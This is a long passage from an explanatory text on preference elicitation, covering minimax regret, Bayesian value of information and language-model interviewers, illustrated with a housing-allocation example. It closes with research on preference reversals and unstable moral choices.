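That is still one constraint for each of the 62 billion cars. But most of these constraints make no difference, because most cars are never the strongest rival to any car worth recommending. *Constraint generation* finds the few constraints that matter.

In the housing example, the program starts with A as the only rival. The safest choice against A alone is A itself, with a regret of 0. The program then checks A against every policy and finds that A's maximum regret is 0.7. The witness is C, so the program adds C to the list of rivals. The safest choice against A and C together is B, with a regret of 0.3. B's maximum regret against every policy is also 0.3, so B is the answer, and the program never had to add B to the list of rivals.

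In the car-rental problem, the same procedure needed 63 constraints and took 15 seconds with hand-set bounds on the utilities. In a house-buying problem with 47,775,744 possible houses, it needed seven constraints and took half a second. Boutilier and colleagues attribute the small numbers of constraints largely to the structure of the utility functions. The time rose steeply when the bounds were looser, so the early questions in an interview take longest to compute. The program can save work by starting each round with the rivals it found in the previous one.

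The program can also stop early. The regret against the listed rivals is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, and the full check of the current choice gives an upper bound. The program can therefore report a range for the minimax regret at any time, which is useful when a person is waiting for her next question.

With GAI structure, the program stores an upper and lower bound for each local utility instead of each house. The house-buying model has 29 factors with 160 local utilities in total, so the program needs 320 bounds rather than a pair for each of 48 million houses. The pairwise regret becomes a sum with one term for each factor. If two houses have the same attribute levels in a factor, that term is zero because the buyer gets the same local utility from both, whatever its value. If the levels differ, the term is the rival's upper bound for that factor minus the chosen house's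 lower bound.

This version assumes that the factors are already on a common scale. Braziunas and Boutilier dropped that assumption in 2007, which makes the problem harder because each local value is multiplied by a scaling constant that is also unknown. But scaling constants are never negative, so the program can first find the worst local values inside each factor and then the worst scaling constants. This two-step method works only if each answer about local values concerns a single factor. It fails when the person compares two complete apartments, because that answer constrains several factors at once. Local questions are therefore easier for the computer to process, as well as easier for the person to answer.

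### Choosing the next question

An obvious strategy, which Boutilier and colleagues call *halve largest gap*, is to pick the utility with the widest range between its bounds and ask whether the true figure is above or below the midpoint. Asking one question for each utility in the model is guaranteed to at least halve an upper limit on the regret. This guarantee is weak, though. With 150 utilities, cutting that limit to an eighth could take 450 questions, many of them about cars that don't exist.

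Their *current-solution strategy* uses only the two options that determine the current regret, which are the one the program would recommend now and its witness. In the 2006 version, the program finds the local utility with the widest range among those that make up either option, and asks about the midpoint of that range. Any answer that raises the recommended option's lower bound or lowers the witness's upper bound reduces the regret between them. The opposite answer leaves that regret unchanged, although the program may then find a better option to recommend.

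Braziunas and Boutilier refined this in 2007 by giving each possible question a score, which estimates how much regret it could remove. For a local bound query, the score is

*S* = *λ* × |*C*| × gap / 2

Here *λ* is the factor's scaling constant, set to the value the adversary would choose, and gap is the width of the range for the local value. *C* is the number of times that local value enters the witness's utility minus the number of times it enters the recommended option's utility. If it enters both equally, *C* is zero and there is no point in asking about it.

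Suppose an applicant can have one of two $900 apartments, a far one with a bus stop or a near one without. The program has bounds of 0.5 to 1 on each apartment's local value and 0.7 to 0.9 on the scaling constant. It currently recommends the far apartment. At worst, that apartment has a local value of 0.5, the near one has 1, and the scaling constant is 0.9, so the regret is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45.

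The score for asking whether the far apartment's local value is at least 0.75 is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5/2 = 0.225. If she says yes, the worst regret falls by that amount, to 0.225. If she says no, the far apartment looks worse than before, so the program switches to the near one. The most she could then lose is 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.5), which is also 0.225.

The 2007 paper gives similar scores for the other kinds of question, so the program can compare a local question with one about complete apartments. The score measures only how useful an answer might be, so a program that always asked the highest-scoring question would sometimes ask a very hard one for a small gain. Braziunas and Boutilier suggest multiplying the scores by a factor for each type of question to account for the effort of answering it. In their experiments, they instead tried leaving out the harder types.

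For comparison questions, the strategy is to ask the person to choose between the recommended option and its witness. The 2006 paper proposes this without testing it. If she prefers the recommended option, the regret between the two falls to zero. If she prefers the witness, the worst regret may not fall, though her answer usually rules out many utility functions.

The housing example shows that this isn't always the best question. At the start, the program recommends B, and A and C tie as witnesses, so it might ask the official to choose between A and B. If she picks A, then A is best and the interview is over. If she picks B, *w* could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.571, and the program recommends C, with a worst regret of 0.157. That would look odd to her, since she has just chosen B over A. Asking about A and C instead guarantees a regret of no more than 0.073 after one answer. The current-solution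 strategy is a rule of thumb whose main merits are that it takes little computation and performs well in tests.

### When to stop

The program computes the regret, asks a question and updates the set of utility functions, repeating these steps until the regret falls to a chosen limit. If the limit is zero, it stops only when it has proved that its recommendation is the best option. With a higher limit, it can stop when the remaining regret is too small to justify the person's effort in answering another question.

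An official would find it hard to say whether a regret of 0.07 is small enough, so it helps to express it in an attribute she understands, such as waiting time. Suppose a speed score of 0 stands for a twelve-month wait and 1 for a two-month wait, with every month counting the same. In the worst case after the first question, *w* is 0.467, so the whole ten-month range is worth 0.533. A regret of 0.073 therefore equals about 1.4 months of waiting. She can decide whether that justifies another question, and for a policy affecting thousands of people it probably does.

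### What the simulations found

Boutilier and colleagues tested their strategies on simulated people, running 45 trials on each problem. One set of utilities was spread evenly over the starting bounds, and another was clustered around the middle.

In the car-rental problem, regret started at about 18 percent of the best car's utility. The current-solution strategy reduced it to below 2 percent after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. In the house-buying problem, regret fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions. The strategy of halving the largest gap did much worse in the car-rental problem because it did not take into account which cars were available.

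On small enough problems, they also tried a strategy that worked out the effect of both answers to every possible question before choosing which to ask. The current-solution strategy did nearly as well with far less computation.

It was still slow on the car-rental problem, averaging 83 seconds per question. Limiting the computation to five seconds did not noticeably change the quality of the questions. An even simpler strategy needed only a tenth of a second. It finds the car that would be best if every utility were at its upper bound and the one that would be best if every utility were at its lower bound, then asks about the utility with the widest range in either. This did almost as well as the full calculation, so an agency without specialist software could still use the method. It would still have to compute the regret occasionally to know when to stop.

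In the 2007 simulations already described, Braziunas and Boutilier cut the regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions, roughly one for every ten of the model's 378 parameters. These results are averaged over 20 simulated customers. The program took about a second to update its recommendation after each answer. Regret fell similarly sharply early on with the apartment database, whose model had 156 parameters.

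The later method needed 40 questions and the earlier one 80, but this does not show that the later method is twice as fast. The 2007 model grouped the 26 attributes into 13 factors, while the earlier model had 36, and the researchers drew the starting bounds at random. The two papers also express regret on different scales. In both papers, regret falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so even a short interview gets a good share of the benefit.

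### What simulated people cannot show

A simulated customer has a complete utility function from the start, with exactly the structure the program assumes. It answers every question correctly, however the question is worded, and its accuracy doesn't drop by the 150th question. The simulations therefore show how much the program could learn from perfect answers. They can't show whether real people could give such answers, whether they would put up with the interview, or whether the factors describe anyone's real preferences.

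The guarantee holds only if the official's answers are correct. Suppose her true weight on need is 0.4. C is then worth 0.58 to her and A is worth 0.48, so she should prefer C, but the difference is small and she says A. The program adopts A and reports a worst regret of 0.073. B is worth 0.6 to her, so her actual regret is 0.12.

The program would not detect the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues point out that none of their strategies produces a question that a person could answer inconsistently, because each question is about something the earlier answers left open. That avoids wasted questions, but it also means that a wrong answer never contradicts an earlier one. A falling regret figure shows that the set of utility functions is shrinking, which would happen just as fast if she answered at random. An interviewer who wants to detect errors has to ask some questions whose answers are already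 implied by earlier ones.

### Forty people looking for somewhere to live

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested the method with forty people in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It keeps an incomplete GAI model of what the user wants and recommends apartments by minimax regret. The researchers wanted to know whether it found the best apartment or one close to it, and whether users understood and accepted minimax regret as a way of choosing. They also examined whether the theoretically correct questions for a GAI model captured people's preferences more accurately.

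Boutilier summarised the findings of what appears to be the same study in his 2009 slides, while the paper was under review. The program arrived at near-optimal choices and took much less time and effort than searching a small database. People found minimax regret comprehensible and "reasonably intuitive", and were very satisfied with the process. They accepted some types of question more readily than others. The slides don't give the number of questions, so they don't confirm the simulated figure of 40.

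This is encouraging because the simulations don't show whether people can answer the questions well enough to get sensible recommendations, and here they did. But the setting was favourable. The apartment search shown in the slides has 100 listings with nine attributes, so a user could look through the alternatives and see whether the program had missed something. Students looking for an apartment also know roughly what they want and live with the results of their own choice. An official choosing an allocation policy has no such experience and is deciding for other people.

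Accepting the rule for one's own apartment also doesn't mean accepting it for a public decision. A student may be happy with the rule because it limits how much she can lose. Someone who has been refused a home might reasonably ask whose loss the program was limiting, since it calculates regret from the preferences of the official it questioned.

### Whether the rule is too cautious

The usual complaint about minimax regret is that the worst case determines the decision, however unlikely that case is. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno describes minimax regret as a criterion of "extreme pessimism" and extends the theory to allow for less pessimism.

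Minimax regret is less pessimistic than *maximin*, which chooses the option whose lowest possible utility is highest. Boutilier's slides compare the two rules using three options and three possible utility functions. The first option is worth 8, 2 or 1 depending on the function, the second is worth 7, 7 or 1, and the third is always worth 2. Maximin chooses the third because it can't fall below 2. Minimax regret chooses the second, as most people probably would, because it is never more than 1 short of the best option.

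The complaint is still reasonable when somebody knows which utility functions are likely. Suppose that nine out of ten officials in this position put a weight of 0.8 on need and the tenth puts a weight of 0.1 on it. Policy A then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.711, and B has 0.6. Minimax regret does not use these probabilities, so it still recommends B, even though B's expected utility is 0.111 lower.

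Boutilier and colleagues reply that such proportions are often unavailable, because it is difficult to say how utility functions are distributed across a varied group of people. The calculations also usually need approximations, whereas upper and lower bounds are easier to get and to work with. They add that a good average is "cold comfort" to the person whose own result is far from the best, and report that procurement clients objected to automated elicitation for this reason. These buyers didn't want to miss savings, even if the odds of doing so were low, and they wanted a guarantee that further questions could save them only a limited amount. Maximum regret gives that guarantee, and it is also an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever the probabilities are.

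Their main reply is that the caution is temporary. The program also uses regret to choose its questions, and after enough of them, little uncertainty remains to be cautious about. In the housing example, an official with a weight of 0.8 would say she prefers A to C, and the program would then recommend A, which was also the best policy based on the probabilities.

This is convincing when the interview can go on until the regret is small. It is less convincing for a survey limited to ten questions about 17 attributes, where a good deal of regret may remain at the end and the worst case then determines the choice. A team in that position should find out whether it has any information about what people like this respondent usually want, because ignoring such information leads to considerably worse decisions.

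An option that nobody chooses can change the rule's recommendation, which is another awkward property that Boutilier and colleagues mention only briefly. Suppose that only A and B are available, and that earlier answers have put *w* between 0.1 and 1. A's maximum regret is 0.33 and B's is 0.30, so the program recommends B. Then policy D is added, which scores 1 on need and 0 on speed. D would be a bad choice, with a maximum regret of 0.5. But if *w* is 1, D outscores B by 0.4 and A by only 0.1. This raises B's maximum regret to 0.40 and leaves A's at 0.33, so the program switches to A.

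The official's preferences have not changed, so whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result. The effect disappears once the regret reaches zero, because the recommended option is then at least as good as every other on the list under every utility function that fits her answers. If an agency has to stop earlier, it should settle the list before the interview begins. It can also rerun the calculation without the options that have no chance of winning to see whether the recommendation changes.

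A team can use both probabilities and regret in the same process. Boutilier and colleagues point to earlier work that uses probabilities to decide which question to ask and regret to decide what to recommend. If the probabilities are wrong, some questions will be poor and the interview will take longer, but the limit on what the person can lose still holds as long as her answers are accurate.

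## Choosing questions by probability and asking them in conversation

Unlike minimax regret, the Bayesian approach accounts for how common each utility function is. It starts by giving a probability to every utility function the person might have, and this starting distribution is called the *prior*. After each answer, the program raises the probability of the functions that fit the answer and lowers that of the rest. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, here averaged over possible utility functions as well as possible results.

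In the housing example, suppose the official's weight on need, *w*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5, and since each policy's utility is linear in *w*, the expected utilities are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.50 for C. The program would recommend B, as it would under minimax regret, but here the reason is that B has the highest expected utility.

### What a question is worth

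A question is worth asking if its answer could lead to a better decision. Its *value of information* is the expected utility of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

*VOI*(*q*) = Σ *P*(*r*) × [max over *x* of *EU*(*x* given *r*)] − max over *x* of *EU*(*x*)

Here *r* stands for each possible answer to question *q*, and *P*(*r*) is the probability of hearing it.

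Suppose the program asks whether the official prefers A or C. She will say A if *w* is above 7/15. Her average weight is then 0.733, which gives A an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.733 = 0.713. If she says C, her average weight is 0.233, which gives C an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.233 = 0.713. Either answer raises the expected utility from 0.60 to 0.713, so the question is worth about 0.113.

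A program that knew *w* exactly could expect 0.721, so this one question achieves 94 percent of the possible gain. A second question, comparing B with the policy she just picked, would add only 0.007 on average. The worst-case regret at the same point was 0.073, ten times as much. If the effort of answering a question is equivalent to a loss of 0.01 for the official, a Bayesian program should stop after one question.

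The calculation can also account for mistakes. If she picks the wrong policy one time in ten, her answer makes some weights less likely but doesn't rule any out, and the question's value falls to 0.076. Later answers can then correct a mistake, which isn't possible with minimax regret.

If earlier answers put *w* between 0.6 and 1, asking whether *w* is above 0.8 would halve the range but would not help choose a policy, because A is the best policy throughout that range.

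### A prior from other people's answers

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built their prior from the utilities of 51 pregnant women who had been interviewed about prenatal testing for an earlier study. The two available tests could detect Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage. Doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the right choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with the condition.

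The model had 108 possible outcomes. The program asks a single gamble question about whichever outcome is most useful, updates the distribution, and often moves on to a different outcome, rather than adjusting one gamble until the woman is indifferent. It doesn't have to check every probability the gamble could use, because the most valuable one always lies where two strategies are equally good. In the housing example, the best place to split the range of *w* is 7/15, where A and C are equal. The program stops when the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set limit.

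Chajewska and colleagues estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women and tested the program on the recorded utilities of the rest. With a looser limit, it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and with a stricter limit, between 5.9 and 9.0. The first question was typically far from the woman's point of indifference, which should make it easy to answer, although the women did not answer these questions in person.

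Under the looser limit, the average loss of utility was no more than 0.04, but the loss in one case was 0.28. The stricter limit reduced the worst loss to 0.087.

### When no single question helps

That program calculates the value of each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) showed that such a program may ask nothing even when a few questions together would be very useful.

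His example uses abstract outcomes, but we can restate it as a housing problem. Six districts form a ring. An applicant would be happy in two neighbouring districts, with a utility of 0.95 each, and unhappy in the other four, with a utility of 0.05 each. The agency doesn't know which two she prefers, and all six neighbouring pairs are equally likely. It has six programmes, each of which places people at random in one of two neighbouring districts. It can also offer her an apartment outside the ring, which has a utility of 0.75 for her whichever districts she prefers.

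Before any questions, each programme is worth 0.35, so the agency would offer the apartment. Suppose it asks whether she would be happy in district 1. If she says yes, her other district must be 2 or 6. The best programme then has an even chance of covering both her districts and otherwise covers one, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, which is still less than the apartment's 0.75. If she says no, the best programme is worth 0.5. The agency would offer the apartment either way, so the question has no value by itself, and neither does the same question about any other district.

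A second question after "yes" would identify her pair and raise her expected utility to 0.95. Three questions are always enough to find the pair. If each question lowers utility by 0.02, the figure Boutilier used, the agency would lose at most 0.06 by asking and gain 0.20. A program that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain because it would never ask the first question.

Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for acting step by step when the true situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the person's utility function. At each step the program either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or makes its final decision. The value of a question includes the value of the questions that could follow it.

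This is the right way to define the problem, but the solution is hard to compute. In his preliminary tests, preparing a strategy for a problem with four outcomes took over three hours on a computer of the time. With the approximations, the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. A safeguard that needs less computation is to look two or three questions ahead whenever no single question seems worthwhile.

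### The best options to offer make the best question

An agency may show an applicant two apartments in the hope that she will take one, or to learn about her preferences from her choice. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) proved that under certain conditions the same set of options is best for both purposes, even though two apartments she would probably like may seem to reveal little about her.

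The table illustrates this with the three housing policies. The middle column gives the expected utility if the official keeps whichever policy she prefers from the pair. The last column gives the expected utility if the program uses her preference to choose a recommendation from all three.

| Pair shown | Value as an offer | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| A and B | 0.664 | 0.705 |
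| B and C | 0.656 | 0.707 |

The pair A and C comes first in both columns. B is the best single policy, but it is not in the best pair because A and C together suit a wider range of officials. A website that lists the two options with the highest expected utility would show B and A, which is a worse pair.

The proof replaces each option in a set with whatever the program would recommend if the person picked it. For the set of A and B, the program would recommend A if she picked A and C if she picked B, so the new set is A and C. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the new set's value as an offer is always at least the old set's value as a question, here 0.713 against 0.705. So if some set made a better question than the best offer does, replacing its options this way would produce an offer better than the best one, which is impossible.

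The same result holds for minimax regret. The current-solution strategy could ask the official to choose between A and B, which would leave a worst-case regret of 0.157. Replacing B with C leaves a regret of at most 0.073. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) proved that changing the current-solution question in this way never makes it worse.

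The replacement step is also much faster. With a database of 506 options, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while repeating the replacement until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds. The resulting set may not be quite the best.

The result assumes that the program looks one question ahead, shows a fixed number of options, and gets error-free answers. If the person picks each of the wrong options with a small constant probability, a slightly weaker version holds, in which the program may show fewer options. If mistakes are more likely when options are close in value, the best offer is only nearly the best question. The result doesn't cover other kinds of question, so asking about a single attribute could be more useful. But where the result applies, the agency doesn't need separate stages for questions and recommendations, and an applicant can stop as soon as she sees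 an apartment she wants.

### When to use probabilities

A team with records from similar people should usually use probabilities, especially if it can ask only a few questions or expects mistakes. Minimax regret suits a team that has no such records or must guarantee a limit on how much each person could lose.

That guarantee can matter even when the records are good. Suppose again that nine in ten officials put a weight of 0.8 on need and the tenth puts a weight of 0.1 on it. A Bayesian program would start by recommending A. Asking about A and C would identify the tenth official, for whom C is worth 0.82 and A only 0.27. Since only one in ten officials is like her, the question's expected gain is 0.055. If the program only asks questions with an expected gain above 0.06, it will skip this one, and she will lose 0.55. People with unusual preferences therefore bear most of the loss when an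 interview stops early. If the records under-represent them, the program will also underestimate how common they are.

Averaging over utility functions also treats a gain of 0.1 under one possible function as equal to a gain of 0.1 under another, though a standard gamble can't establish that they are equal. Boutilier acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. Minimax regret also compares the sizes of losses under different functions, so the difficulty is not a reason to prefer it.

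### Letting a language model ask

All these methods need a list of attributes and questions in a fixed form, whereas a language model can ask about anything and accept an answer in ordinary words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. After five minutes, it predicted the person's answers about new cases from the conversation.

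Some of the 388 participants, who were mostly online workers, answered questions about which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. For comparison, others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraph on all three subjects, and people generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. GATE's advantage over the other methods was statistically significant for articles and email but not for the moral question, where the study could easily have missed a modest effect because it had only 20 to 30 people per group.

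The rules people wrote sometimes did not match their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A concrete example can reveal exceptions that people might not think of while writing a general rule.

### Probabilities choose and the language model phrases

GATE has no utility function and no explicit measure of its remaining uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces OPEN, a system that splits elicitation between two models.

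1. A language model lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. A Bayesian model gives each feature an uncertain weight, with more uncertainty for the features near the top of the ranking.
3. The Bayesian model considers pairs of options, each with two of the ten features, and picks the pair that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.
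4. The language model turns that pair into an ordinary question, with examples.
5. The person chooses, and the Bayesian model updates the weights.

In the housing example, the Bayesian model might select the comparison between A and C. The language model could then phrase it as a question: "Would you rather give most homes to the people in greatest need, with a ten-month wait, or give little weight to need and cut the wait to three months?"

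OPEN picks questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights, whether or not the answers would change a decision. This is reasonable for news, where the system will recommend many different articles. An agency choosing one policy should instead pick questions by their value of information.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 online participants per version. Each participant answered questions for five minutes, then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those of a version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons. They also improved more than those of a version that showed participants only the list of features and left them to work out what each option meant, which left one participant "thoroughly confused". People found OPEN no more demanding than the other versions. The weights it learned predicted their choices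 better than their own rankings of the features did.

OPEN is limited by accepting only a choice between two options. When GPT-4 made the predictions, it did far better after open questions than after comparisons, presumably because people said more. The study is also two years old, and newer models may be better at keeping track of weights. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes another hybrid, PEBOL, which also uses a Bayesian method to guide a language model's questions.

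### Naming the values and letting people edit

In a much larger and more recent study, *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked 450 people to make 20 choices about moral dilemmas and another 449 to make 20 choices between films. When two options differ in thousands of ways, a single choice doesn't show which difference mattered. So the researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as tradition, privacy or emotional depth. They then fitted each person's preferences using only those ten.

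This predicted people's other choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It also did at least about as well as ten dimensions chosen only to capture the most statistical variation. An agency can therefore use dimensions that people understand without losing accuracy, at least on subjects like these.

Some participants could also see and correct what the model had inferred from each choice. Letting them keep or remove each inference improved the predictions by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but not at all for films. Letting them adjust each inference on a five-step scale, from skipping a kind of film to loving it, improved the predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the model had little other information. The median session took 14 minutes for dilemmas and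 10 for films, so corrections are a practical way to get more out of a short survey.

### An hour of conversation that predicted nothing

A long conversation can be much less useful than a few choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), 46 adults typed answers to a language model's questions for about an hour. The model asked ten questions about different parts of their psychology, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict those answers from the interview.

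It scored 40.0 percent with the full interview and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7 percent. Su and colleagues also compared the tailored follow-up questions with four fixed ones for 26 of the participants and found no reliable difference.

A better predictor would probably not have been much more accurate with the same interviews. Su and colleagues had a second language model search the transcripts for evidence that could have prevented each error on the multiple-choice questions. In 85 percent of cases, it found nothing that distinguished the person's answer from the alternatives. No human checked these judgements, though a model from another company largely agreed. People had described their fears, habits and relationships, which were somewhat relevant to most dilemmas but didn't show which answer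 they would choose.

This helps to explain why Wojtowicz and colleagues did better. Their participants made the same kind of choices the model had to predict. Su and colleagues recommend asking about specific trade-offs that resemble the eventual decision, and about what people have done in the past. Their own four fixed questions partly did this and didn't help, so the questions probably have to be very close to the decision. A housing interviewer should ask whether an applicant would wait six more months to live near her sister, which will reveal much more than asking how important family is to her.

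Open conversation is better suited to finding out which values to ask about. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) scores an interview by how well it covers a list of topics and how many relevant new topics it brings up, with a penalty for length. It simulates how the conversation might continue and favours questions with a high expected score. In a study with 70 people from seven professions, participants and others in their professions rated its interviews as better and more adaptive than those of a simpler system. They also confirmed that it found concerns specific to their work that the simpler system missed.

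The best type of question also changes during a conversation. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that neither questions about attributes nor questions about particular items worked best at every stage. People have mixed opinions of the conversational format. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents found an AI interview more engaging than a standard survey, and a large majority said it captured their views much better. Yet many said they would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers, while those who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the AI interview.

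### Whether a fluent interviewer leads people

An articulate interviewer can lead people to endorse views that aren't their own. The risk is greater if people often construct their preferences while they are deciding, as Viappiani and Boutilier note from behavioural economics, because a question can then help create the preference it is meant to measure.

In one follow-up from the questionnaire for *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), the AI asks, "Could you be more specific?" In another, it says, "I interpreted your answer as generally being about", names a topic, and asks if that is correct. A respondent who is tired or unsure may simply agree with the AI's interpretation.

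There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Li and colleagues found no shift in the judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4, compared with people who had only written a paragraph. This is some evidence against large effects, but the groups were small, and the study compared the share of each group that said yes to each question, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

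Some individual comments are more concerning. One person who answered GPT-4's open questions told Handa and colleagues that GPT-4 had missed much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and the transcript supported the complaint. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared a chart of their values from a standard survey with one that a language model had inferred from their chats. Without knowing which was which, 75 percent preferred the survey's chart. But one participant said they might answer the survey in a "more opinionated" way if they took it again, as the AI had.

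An agency can't rely on people to notice when a profile is wrong. In the film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants who could keep or remove inferences preferred the resulting profiles to those based on their choices alone, although these profiles predicted their choices no better. The study did not show that the model had misled anyone. In the OPEN study, participants thought that GPT-4's own comparisons had covered their preferences well, but they lowered their ratings after seeing the test articles.

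A hybrid reduces the risk because the agency knows what each question is meant to compare and can check the wording against it. The language model can still bias the answer by adding details that are not in the comparison, such as calling one apartment "peaceful" and another "remote" when they are equally far from the shops. For a decision as important as housing, staff should approve the wording in advance and let the program choose only which question comes next. In open conversation, the interviewer should ask people to explain an answer before offering an interpretation of it. The agency can also give two randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same comparison. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is influencing the weights.

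## Checking whether the answers can be relied on

Minimax regret and value of information are ways to use a person's answers, but both methods depend on those answers being reliable. The wording of a question can determine the answer, and the person may answer differently next week or choose differently when the decision is real. She may also answer carefully and consistently but still ask for something that is bad for her.

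### When the question produces the preference

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet offered a high chance of a small win, the other a lower chance of a bigger win. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same with their own money. This is a *preference reversal*, in which two ways of asking produce opposite rankings of the same options. If a program used only one of the answers, its estimate of a person's preferences would depend as much on how the question was asked as on the person.

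Housing applicants could reverse their preferences in the same way. Suppose an applicant can have a distant apartment in four months or wait longer for one near her sister. The interviewer asks how long the wait for the nearer apartment would have to be for the two options to be equally good, and she says nine months. He then offers her the distant apartment in four months or the nearer one in twelve, and she picks the nearer one. Her matching answer implies that living near her sister is worth five extra months of waiting, but her choice implies that it is worth at least eight.

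Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. The applicant's reversal fits what they call the *prominence effect*: people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. People's preferences may also change depending on whether the difference between options is described as a loss or a gain, and a number mentioned early can pull later answers towards it.

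A team can test for these effects by asking about the most important trade-off in two formats. It might use a choice and a matching question, or describe the same two months once as a delay and once as a saving. If the answers conflict, it is better to show the person both, explain what each implies and ask which she stands by than to average them into a number she never endorsed. If she can't say, the program should treat both weights as possible and check whether the recommendation depends on which is right.

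Screen design can help people reflect. In three studies, Pommeranz and colleagues found that participants liked undemanding methods but seemed willing to make more effort when a method let them express more. They also found it helpful to explore how their interests, their preferences and the outcomes were linked. For instance, an applicant could change the weight on waiting time and immediately see which apartment moves to the top of the list.

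Liking a method is not evidence that it works, though. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a comparison in which people were less willing to accept decision software that forced them to make explicit trade-offs. They found it harder to use and thought it less accurate, but its advice was not necessarily worse.

### When the answer changes from one day to the next

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of invented kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their attributes shuffled.

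The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people, all but five of whom changed an answer at least once. Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1 percent of the time on three easy pairs and 12 to 14 percent of the time on three hard pairs.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. The clearest pattern was that people changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal by that person's estimated weights.

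Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73 percent. This small gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which gave those models far more data and less random error.

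A better comparison is an artificial participant who always followed a fixed rule. Models of that participant's separate sessions agreed on only 89 percent of pairs, so a little over half of the 20 percent disagreement could come from fitting a model to 60 answers, and the rest from people changing how they decide.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Models fitted to different sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

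Some participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Other participants kept changing the weight they gave to each attribute. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show why someone changed. The changes made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for participants whose answers and fitted models were both stable.

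People answer close comparisons less reliably, which is a problem for programs that choose their own questions. A question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly is informative because the program can't predict the answer. Often, though, the answer is unpredictable because the person hardly prefers either option. A Bayesian program should therefore use a higher error rate for close comparisons than for easy ones. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefit of letting a program choose questions this way depends on how much people's preferences and responses vary.

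Repeating a question reduces the noise in the answers. If an official gives her usual answer to a hard question 85 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of three answers will match her usual answer 94 percent of the time, and the majority of five will match it 97 percent of the time. The occasions should be days apart, since someone who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it. If she is changing her mind, however, the majority will favour her old view, so the interviewer should ask her why the answers differ.

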